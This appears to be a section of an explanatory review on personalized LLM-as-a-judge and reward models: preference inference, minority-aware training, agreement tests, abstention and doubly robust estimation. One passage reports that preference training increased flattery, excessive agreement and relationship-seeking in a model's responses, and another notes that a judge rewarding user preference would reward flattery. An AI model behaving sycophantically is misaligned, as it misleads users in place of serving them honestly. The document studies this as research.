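Judges are much worse at inferring a person's preferences from their history than at following a stated rubric. When Ma and colleagues replaced the rubric with ten items from the user's history, the reward models they tested became less accurate than they had been with no information at all. When the researchers trained a separate model to guess the rubric from the history, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the no-information level. Among reward models trained to use a profile, adding the profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for those built on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only five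 of 15 for those built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

### Past judgments in place of demographics

Past judgments are still more useful than demographics. *P-GenRM* compares the two on a subset of PRISM that an earlier team had filtered for difficult questions on which people's tastes differ. The judges were two Llama 3.1 models without special training.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
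|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Past preferences | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Instructions to infer a persona and criteria first | 58.3% | 61.6% |

Demographics added less than one point, about the size of the measurement error, while past preferences added three to four. In the last row, the judge first described the person and listed weighted criteria for the question, then scored the responses. The larger model gained more from this step, which suggests it had not been fully using the information. The judge in He et al. also gained a few points when it was given annotators' recorded reasoning along with their past judgments.

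Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, turn past judgments into short written preferences. Three annotators each compared the same 1,000 pairs of responses, covering eight kinds of task such as coding, translation and creative writing. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model reads a pair that the person has judged and writes a statement explaining why they might have preferred the response they chose. It does this for ten pairs from each kind of task.
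2. The judge applies each statement to all the sampled pairs.
3. The researchers look for the combination of statements whose majority vote best reproduces the person's choices.
4. The judge applies that combination to new pairs, again by majority vote.

Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points across four judge models. Llama 3.1 8B went from 60.3% to 67.9%, and Qwen3 14B from 66.9% to 72.8%. Qwen3 14B improved by 22.9 points on translation but not at all on math or question answering, where people probably agree more about what makes a good answer.

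It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from personalization. The new verdicts combine several votes, which would reduce random errors even if the statements were useless. The statements may also describe what most people like. When Li and colleagues applied the method to RewardBench, a test of general response quality with no individual users, it reached 90.6%, ahead of several well-known judges without special training. Swapping statements between annotators, as He and colleagues did with past judgments, would help settle the question, but Li and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report accuracy on the items where an annotator disagreed with the other two, and three people are too few to reveal much about minority opinions.

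### Personas that contradict expectations

Better information won't help if the judge overrides it, as Liu and colleagues' writing models sometimes did when a stated opinion was unusual for the persona's group. Chu and colleagues' training method for such personas is called QuirkyMind. It represents the person in two ways, or "streams", so that a detail in the prompt has less chance of getting lost:

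1. One stream contains the exact words of the person's background and the question. The other contains a numerical summary of their meaning, which a small network converts into 32 artificial tokens that the language model can read.
2. The model works through a series of survey questions that the person has answered. Training pulls its internal representation of the person toward the answer they gave and away from the other options.
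3. In alternation with this, training adjusts the artificial tokens so that the model also becomes more likely to write the correct answer.
4. The researchers freeze these parts and train a small set of additional weights for the final task.

The loss in the second step is:

*L* = −log [ exp(*s*(*r*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*r*′)) ], summed over all answer options *r*′

Here *r* is the person's real answer, and *s* measures how similar an answer's representation is to the model's representation of the person. The loss is small only if the real answer is clearly more similar to the person's representation than the alternatives are, so it penalizes a model that represents an unusual liberal as a typical one.

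Chu and colleagues tested the method on seven topics from Pew surveys, with separate groups of people for training and testing. They counted a case as incongruous if the person's answer differed from the most common one in their group, which was true of 61% of cases. The table shows accuracy for two of the three models.

| Model and type of case | Background only | One past answer | Full method |
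|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, congruous | 29.3% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, incongruous | 27.8% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 8B, congruous | 28.5% | 30.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral 8B, incongruous | 26.8% | 28.6% | 38.2% |

(The table leaves out Llama because its published results conflict. Its overall accuracy on politics is 48.4%, but its accuracy is 17.9% on congruous cases and 12.3% on incongruous ones, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts.)

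Accuracy also rose on incongruous cases, where people hold unexpected opinions, by 8.7 points for Qwen and 11.4 for Mistral. But it rose slightly more on congruous cases, so the gap widened from 1.5 to 3.3 points for Qwen and from 1.7 to 2.4 for Mistral. Even the best accuracy is low, given that guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

The full method also let the model see several of the person's past answers, an advantage the first column lacked. An experiment that removed parts of the method could have shown how much the two streams contributed, but it used only Llama. On PersonaChat, a dataset of more conventional characters, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than QuirkyMind (99.9% against 97.6%). QuirkyMind also scored higher on a measure of stereotype exaggeration (0.862 against 0.725), although one of its aims is to avoid stereotypes. The method predicts survey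 answers, and no one has yet shown that it improves a judge of chatbot responses.

### Training for the minority without losing the majority

A reward model can learn from uncommon preferences only if they have enough influence on its training. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, address the problem that most training examples come from people with common tastes. Their method starts from the margin, the difference between the scores of the response a user preferred, *y*ʷ, and the one they rejected, *y*ˡ:

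*m* = *r*(*x*, *h*, *y*ʷ) − *r*(*x*, *h*, *y*ˡ)

Here *x* is the question and *h* is information about the user. A positive margin means that the model agrees with the user. Ordinary training minimizes the average of:

*L*(BTL) = −log σ(*m*)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, in which σ turns the margin into the probability that the user prefers *y*ʷ. If 85% of users belong to the majority and everyone supplies the same number of examples, the majority also accounts for 85% of the average. PAFO counteracts this in three stages:

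1. It trains a personalized reward model on everyone's data. This model fits the majority best.
2. It continues training copies of that model on minority users alone, one copy for each minority group. These are the specialists.
3. It trains a final model, which begins as a copy of a specialist, on everyone's data. For each example, the final model learns to match the margin of whichever earlier model suits the user's group.

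The loss for matching the earlier model, or "teacher", is:

*L*(distill) = −[ *q*ₜ log *q*ₛ + (1 − *q*ₜ) log(1 − *q*ₛ) ]

*q*ₜ is the teacher's probability that the user prefers *y*ʷ, and *q*ₛ is the final model's. The complete loss also includes the users' real choices, so that the final model doesn't simply copy its teachers' mistakes:

*L*(PAFO) = *α* *L*(BTL) + (1 − *α*) *L*(distill)

The second loss does the balancing because it pushes on the margin with a strength equal to the difference between the specialist's probability and the final model's. Suppose the specialist gives a minority user's choice a margin of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the final model gives it a margin of −1 (27%). The push is then 0.61. It disappears once the final model also reaches 88%, so training concentrates on users whom the model still serves badly.

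Zhao and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users has a different mixture of preferences, and the minority are the 15 who agree least with the others. In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of the three minority styles.

| Model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
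|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, extra weight on minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The ordinary reward model was right about DSP's minority users only 31.5% of the time, well below chance, because it applied the majority's taste to them. PAFO was 43 points more accurate, and 38 of those points came from giving the model information about the user. Two other personalized methods, which represented users differently, left minority accuracy on DSP at 31% to 34%, so personalization doesn't automatically help people with unusual tastes.

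Because the specialist concentrated on the minority alone, its accuracy for DSP's majority fell to 49.4%. PAFO avoided that loss but kept only about a third of the specialist's advantage for minority users. Its lead over simply giving minority examples more weight is also small, at five more correct verdicts out of 300 on Personal-LLM.

### Missing labels and small groups

Zhao and colleagues' final model can be used without knowing which group a user belongs to, but training it requires that information. Their users were simulated, so they could easily get it by calculating whether each of the other 99 users would agree with each of a user's choices. Real datasets seldom allow this. Participants in PRISM, for example, mostly rated responses in their own conversations, so there are no other people's ratings of the same responses to compare.

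Demographic labels are a poor substitute because they don't identify minority opinions. A single label also fits badly when someone disagrees with the majority about politics but not writing style. Zhao and colleagues warn that grouping people inaccurately could fail to help those who most need it, while making the model look fair.

Small groups also make overfitting more likely, where a model learns accidental features of its few examples. The specialist for Personal-LLM had 300 training examples, and each DSP specialist had 500. That may be enough when everyone in a group has the same simulated taste, but real people who share an unusual opinion on one question may have little else in common. The test users were also the training users, and the model had learned an individual code for each of them, so the results don't show how well it would work for new users.

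### Borrowing from similar users

*P-GenRM* avoids the need for labels by forming its own groups. Its judge, built on Llama 3.1, writes a description of the user's preferences, a set of weighted criteria and then a score for each response. The training began with examples from OpenAI's o3 and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the reward was:

*R* = 0.5 × *PR* + 1.0 × *OR*

*OR* is 1 if the judge scores the user's preferred response higher and 0 otherwise. *PR* is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the reasoning covers the user's stated criteria. *PR* discourages the judge from reaching the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the user. A last stage added progressively harder examples. On PRISM, the 8B version was right 57.1% of the time after the initial examples, 63.8% after reinforcement learning and 65.3% after the last stage.

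The method then sorts users' preference descriptions into 50 clusters, or "prototypes". To judge a response for one person, it can combine several attempts based on that person's history with attempts based on similar users:

score = average from the person's own history + average from similar users' histories

Combining sixteen of the person's own attempts with eight from similar users raised accuracy on PRISM to 68.1%. Using thirty-two of the person's own attempts gave 67.7%, so most of the benefit came from repeated attempts, not the other users. Using only eight similar users reduced accuracy to 57.7%. The formula also gives both averages equal weight, however much is known about the person, which could pull someone with an unusual opinion toward the cluster's view. Partial pooling would give the person's own record more weight as it grew.

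Accuracy was not consistently worse in small clusters. The clusters contained between 18 and 930 samples, and macro accuracy, which gives each cluster equal weight, was 65.21%, almost the same as the 65.32% obtained by counting every sample equally.

Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% between clusters, but much of that variation could be chance. The standard deviation was 4.0 points, and sampling alone would give a cluster of the median size, 105 samples, a standard error of about 4.7 points. The more serious limitation is that small clusters don't necessarily represent minority opinions. The clusters group people by the judge's descriptions of them, so someone whose unusual taste the judge missed could end up in a large cluster. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the verdicts that most people would reject, where regression to the majority would appear.

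### When a correction harms one persona

People within a group disagree too, so a correction that suits the group on average can make the judge worse for some of its members. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method meant to limit this problem without training. DISCA adjusts a model's answers to match a country's moral preferences. It runs the same question with four personas based on survey data, three for different age groups and one for the whole country, and averages how strongly each favors one option.

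Suppose the model's default is 0 on a scale where positive numbers favor option B. Three personas are at +2 and the fourth is at −2, for an average of +1. Moving the model to +1 brings it one point closer to three personas, but it is now three points from the fourth instead of two. DISCA therefore searches near the average for a better compromise. It calculates each persona's gain *g*, which is how much closer the model has moved to that persona, and values it as follows:

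*v*(*g*) = *g*ᵅ for a gain, and −*κ*(−*g*)ᵅ for a loss

When *κ* is above 1, a loss to one persona counts more than an equal gain to another. The method keeps the adjustment only to the extent that two separate searches agree. It also pulls each answer toward earlier answers for the same country.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, using the preferences of people in 20 countries. DISCA reduced the distance between the models' preferences and people's by 10% to 24% for six models and by 3% for the seventh. Most of the benefit came from averaging the personas and pulling answers toward earlier ones. Removing the search for a compromise made the results very slightly better.

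The content of the personas sometimes mattered little. DISCA reduced Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.449 to 0.356, and using another country's personas raised the error by only 0.001 to 0.003, compared with about 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B. So the 7B model's improvement can't have come mainly from knowledge of the particular country. Some of it may come from making answers less extreme, which lowers the error on this measure.

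DISCA's extra penalty for losses also did not prevent them. By the method's own measure, at least one of the four personas was worse off in 51.4% of scenarios with Qwen2.5-7B and 53.3% with Qwen2.5-14B. The personas are synthetic, so these figures don't measure harm to real people, but they show that a judge can move closer to a country's average while moving away from some of the people in it. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest an explicit limit on how much any one persona can lose.

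## What follows for a judge that is meant to serve every user?

A developer who wants a judge to serve every user has to check separately how well it serves the people it is most likely to fail, because an average over all users can hide those failures. Using the verdicts to select responses, train models or discard uncertain cases can make the failures worse.

### What an average hides

Suppose a judge predicts the choices of 90% of users with 80% accuracy and those of the other 10% with 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing between two responses. Its overall accuracy is:

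0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

The 77% average makes the judge look only slightly worse than one that is right 80% of the time for everyone. It also gives a developer little reason to fix the problem, because raising the minority's accuracy to 80% would add only three points. A change that raised the majority's accuracy by one point and lowered the minority's by nine would leave the average at 77%.

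Breaking the results down by group helps only if the test is large enough. In a test of 500 verdicts, about 50 would come from the minority, so the estimated accuracy on those 50 would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. The developer could not reliably tell 50% accuracy from 60%.

### Testing a judge against the whole pool

Developers often justify replacing human raters with a model by showing that it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, turn this idea into a statistical test, which works as follows:

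1. Draw a random sample of items, with three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the model's.
3. Measure the agreement among the labels before and after the replacement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

With *R*ₕ for the agreement among the human labels and *R*ₘ for the agreement after the replacement, the test calculates:

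Δ = *R*ₘ − *R*ₕ

ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ)

The margin ε allows the model to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.20, for example, the margin is 0.08. The model passes if Δ + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The test works well when each item has a correct answer. On a set of images with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human rater. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

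When raters hold different views, the test favors a model that follows the larger group. Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters in two groups, with each group having its own correct label for every item. A model that followed the larger group often passed, sometimes even when it made somewhat more random errors than the human raters. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the humans.

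An example with nine raters in one group and one in the other shows why. After the replacement, the model's label joins two human labels, and 80% of the time both come from the larger group. A model that faithfully represents the tenth rater therefore looks like a bad rater. Omar and colleagues intend this result, because they designed the test to measure whether a model preserves the judgment that raters share.

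### Testing each group separately

Omar and colleagues propose two variants for developers who want to represent different views. The group-wise variant runs the same test within each group, using only human labels from that group's members. They tried it on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The raters' age, education, gender and race define 13 overlapping groups.

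Four models passed when the labels came from the whole pool: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma, a fairly small open-weight model, also passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two other groups as well.

All of these failures were narrow, and some could be due to chance. If a good model had a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests, it would pass all of them only about half the time. Three models failing for the same group looks less like chance, but the test compared them all with the same 22 Latinx raters, so an unusual sample would have affected all three.

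The test was also strictest for Latinx raters, because they agreed with one another more than any other group did (0.25, compared with 0.14 for White raters), which made the margin smaller. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and eight of the 13 groups fell below that level, so some of Gemma's passes mean little. None of the models received a persona prompt, so the experiment shows which groups their defaults fit but doesn't test whether a persona would help.

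The equivalence variant needs no group labels. It requires Δ to stay within the margin in both directions, so a model also fails if it makes the labels too uniform. A judge that always gave the majority's label would raise agreement and pass the ordinary test but could fail this one.

But the equivalence variant needs more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin, a model exactly as error-prone as the human raters passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. A failure is also ambiguous, because a model more accurate than the raters would fail too.

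Neither variant reliably finds people whose opinions are unusual for their group. Omar and colleagues point out that choosing raters who disagree doesn't solve this, since it would also pick raters who made mistakes.

### When the judge's scores choose the response

A judge's errors matter more when its scores decide which of several candidate responses a user sees. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive an approximate formula for the result:

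expected quality for the user ≈ *μ* + *ρσc*√(ln *N*)

Here *μ* is the average quality of the candidates by the user's own standard, *σ* is how much they vary, *N* is the number of candidates, and *c* is a constant. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the user's preferences. If *ρ* is zero, the judge's pick is no better for the user than a random one. If *ρ* is negative, the pick is worse than random, and adding candidates makes it worse still.

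For Ines, who dislikes caveats, a judge that rewards caution could easily have a negative *ρ*. Going from 5 candidates to 30 would then increase her loss by about 45%. The gain for someone who shares the judge's taste would increase by the same proportion, so the average over users could improve.

A judge's scores can correlate negatively with what a user wants. Zhang and He generated texts for people who had already written their own versions, and treated the overlap in wording as a measure of what each person wanted. For scholarly paper titles, a reward model trained on everyone's data ranked the candidates in the wrong direction for 46% of requests. Training a separate model for each user reduced this to 37%. But on product reviews, the separate models' scores were almost useless for a quarter of the 20 users.

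The experiment used trained reward models, not persona-conditioned judges, and overlap in wording is a crude measure of preference. The experiment shows that selection can backfire, but not how often a persona prompt would make it do so.

### When the judge's scores train a model

Training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Developers usually reward a model for responses that raters prefer, while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, which is typically its own earlier version. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share *p* of raters prefers response *y* to the alternative, the best possible model under these rules produces *y* with a probability proportional to:

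π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/β)

π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model finds both responses equally likely. If 80% of raters prefer *y*, the odds become (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one. Even a 55–45 split becomes roughly 88–12.

Perfectly accurate labels would not prevent this, because the formula has no term for the user. A persona-conditioned judge may predict Ines's choices correctly, but she gains nothing if the developer then pools the verdicts and trains a model that receives no information about its users.

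If the model receives the persona during training, *p* becomes the share of verdicts for people with that persona, and the judge's errors start to matter. Suppose that, given personas like Ines's, the judge wrongly favors the cautious response in 70% of comparisons. By the same formula, the trained model would give such people the cautious response more than 99.9% of the time.

That last step is an inference. Slocum and colleagues proved the formula and also saw a loss of variety in practice, when a model trained in the standard way kept giving the doctor in its stories the same name. But they did not train a model on a persona-conditioned judge's verdicts and then ask people with unusual tastes to rate it. Real training also stops short of the theoretical best, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

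There is direct evidence that training amplifies what raters reward. When Kirk and colleagues trained Llama on the preferences of PRISM participants, its responses became longer. On ten-point scales, flattery and excessive agreement rose by 0.50, and efforts to form a personal relationship with the user rose by 0.63. Participants tended to give higher ratings to responses with these traits.

In the same experiment, participants rated the model trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points higher on average, out of 100, than the standard one. A minority could still have been worse off, but the result shows that people's preferences overlapped enough for most of them to benefit from pooled training.

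The reference model can also introduce bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the reference model gives a response zero probability, training cannot raise that probability, however high the reward. The paper calls this preference collapse. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) uses separate reference models for majority and minority users for a related reason.

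Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to reward variety separately from closeness to the reference model. With the right setting, the model's responses reproduce an 80–20 split among raters, although the researchers found that quality starts to fall before the match is exact. This preserves the minority's response but doesn't direct it to the people who want it, so if the model chooses at random, Ines still gets the wrong response four times out of five.

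### Who loses when the judge declines to answer

A judge that is unsure can decline to give a verdict. Whether this helps the minority depends on how often the judge declines their cases and on what happens to those cases next. Take 1,000 cases from the judge that is right for 80% of majority cases and 50% of minority ones, and suppose that it declines whenever its certainty is low:

| | Majority | Minority | All |
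|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cases the judge answers | 675 (75%) | 40 (40%) | 715 (71.5%) |
| Correct answers | 594 | 22 | 616 |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 88% | 55% | 86% |

These rates are invented, but they show how the reported accuracy can rise from 77% to 86% while the minority gains little. Sixty percent of the minority's cases now have no verdict, compared with 25% of the majority's. If the developer trains a model only on the answered cases, the minority's share of the data falls from 10% to 5.6%.

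*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this risk in other kinds of model. Declining uncertain cases raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. For some of the worst-served groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell, because the models were more confident when they were wrong. Models trained to be about equally accurate for every group did not have this problem, so it is better to fix the gap before adding a certainty threshold.

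The opposite pattern is just as plausible for a judge that has fallen back on its default. It may predict with high confidence that Ines would prefer the cautious response, and so give the wrong answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar weakness in judges that could answer that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting but still chose a side too often. A rule based on certainty cannot catch these cases if nothing in the judge's output marks them as doubtful.

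*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a different rule, which withholds a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. A subgroup therefore does not lose coverage just because it is small. The method predicts outcomes from recorded data, so applying it to a judge would require real verdicts from that subgroup.

When a judge declines to give a verdict, what replaces the verdict matters as much as whose cases are declined. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point about courts, where a system that declines uncertain cases leaves the decision to a human judge. Women and people from racialized communities may have their cases declined more often, and whether that harms them depends on how well the human judge decides alone. For a judge of chatbot responses, the best option is to ask the user. Sending Ines's case to an ordinary rater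 could replace the model's default with the majority's taste.

### Correcting the average with real ratings

A small sample of real ratings can correct a persona-conditioned judge's estimate of how users rate a system on average. The sample usually has its own bias, however, because the people who agree to rate responses differ from the people who use the system. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two sources in a way that can tolerate flaws in either. The method, which Guerdan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has three steps:

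1. Train a model to predict people's real ratings from their characteristics, the response and the persona-conditioned judge's rating. Average its predictions over the intended users.
2. For each person in the sample, subtract the prediction from the real rating.
3. Average these differences, giving more weight to kinds of people and conversations that the sample underrepresents, and add the result to the first average.

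In symbols:

estimate = average of *μ̂* over intended users + average of *α̂*(*Y* − *μ̂*) over the sample

*Y* is a real rating, *μ̂* is the prediction, and *α̂* is the weight. Suppose the predictions average 70 out of 100, and the sample contains 80 younger people and 20 older ones. The younger people's real ratings are 2 points below the predictions, and the older people's are 12 points below. The simple average of these differences is a correction of −4. But if half of the intended users are older, the two groups are weighted equally, so the correction is −7 and the estimate is 63.

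The method is called doubly robust because only one of its two parts, the predictions or the weights, has to be right. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of person, the differences average out to zero and the weights hardly matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in the predictions. More precisely, the product of the two parts' errors has to shrink fast enough as the data grow. The weights also account for people who drop out.

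Guerdan and colleagues tested how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true average. This table shows three of the methods they compared, averaged over many conditions:

| Method | Fully simulated data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the sampled ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The zeros for persona ratings arose partly because the researchers deliberately added errors to those ratings. The "human" ratings for PRISM also came from GPT-5, though those for DICES came from people. Even so, the doubly robust method did far better than either source alone, though its 86% on DICES fell short of the intended 95%.

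The correction lowers the estimated average by 7 points but doesn't show which individual predictions were wrong, so a developer can't use it to work out which of two responses Ines would prefer. It can estimate the average rating for a group such as older users, or how much that group's ratings vary, but only if the sample includes enough of its members. With two older people instead of 20, each would carry ten times the weight, and one unusual rating could distort the result.

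The method also assumes that sampled raters and intended users with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same response alike. If older people who volunteer as raters are more patient with caveats than other older people, and nothing in the data records this difference, weighting will not correct it.

### Whose standard should the judge apply?

Even with better measurement, someone must decide what the judge should aim for. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that models should learn what each individual wants. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the pooled preferences favors directness and suits the 40% badly. Someone who is also in the minority on tone and level of detail gets a response that is wrong in all three ways. Pooling preferences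 therefore means choosing whom to serve, even if nobody does so deliberately.

Pooled models may already satisfy most people. Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since adapting a model to each participant raised ratings by only 1.5 points out of 100 compared with training on everyone's preferences. The two models also did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. But Gârbacea argues that average satisfaction hides the people whom pooling serves worst, and a small average gain could include large gains for a few people.

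Gârbacea goes too far, however, in presenting personalization as an improvement for minorities that does not harm the majority. When He and colleagues gave their judges past judgments, this helped the annotators whom the default fitted worst but slightly lowered accuracy for the rest. Personalization may be worth that loss of accuracy, but a developer has to measure it.

Another position is that a judge should serve individuals but shouldn't guess their preferences from demographics. One reason is that persona prompts can harm specific groups. Another is that people find some methods of personalization more acceptable than others. Kirk and colleagues' participants gave an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that learn from explicit ratings or stated preferences, but 52 to methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history. Zhang and colleagues likewise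 argue that the user should ideally judge a personalized response. The reward models they trained to judge such responses reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

Asking has limits too, because people may not be able to describe what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's stated priorities among broad qualities revealed little about how much weight they gave to length, while concrete requests were more informative. Asking Ines how long an answer should be, or whether she wants caveats, would therefore be more useful than asking how much she values clarity. The study recommends testing any such method on the same person's later choices and comparing it with a strong baseline that uses pooled preferences.

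A developer who keeps demographics out of the judge's prompt may still have reason to collect them. Without group labels, nobody could have found that three of the models on DICES-350 failed among Latinx raters. Volunteers could provide their demographics for testing, while the judge itself relies on what users say they want.

A third position is that some standards should be the same for everyone. A false statement does not become true because a user likes it, and a judge that rewarded whatever each person preferred would also reward flattery. Common standards also make a system easier to audit, since outsiders can check whether it follows them. Gârbacea accepts this position and proposes limits on personalization. Style, tone, length and format can follow the user, value-laden subjects need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for all.

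A judge could apply these limits by checking accuracy and safety without the persona, then using the persona to choose among the responses that pass. The hard part is deciding what the first check should cover. The judge can respect Ines's taste by favoring an answer about repairing a washing machine that has no caveats, but an answer that omits a warning about a dangerous combination of medicines could harm her.

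People also disagree about safety itself. In DICES-350, on which three models failed, people rated whether conversations were safe, so a common standard based on the pooled ratings could fit some groups worse than others. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values, but does not specify who would take part.
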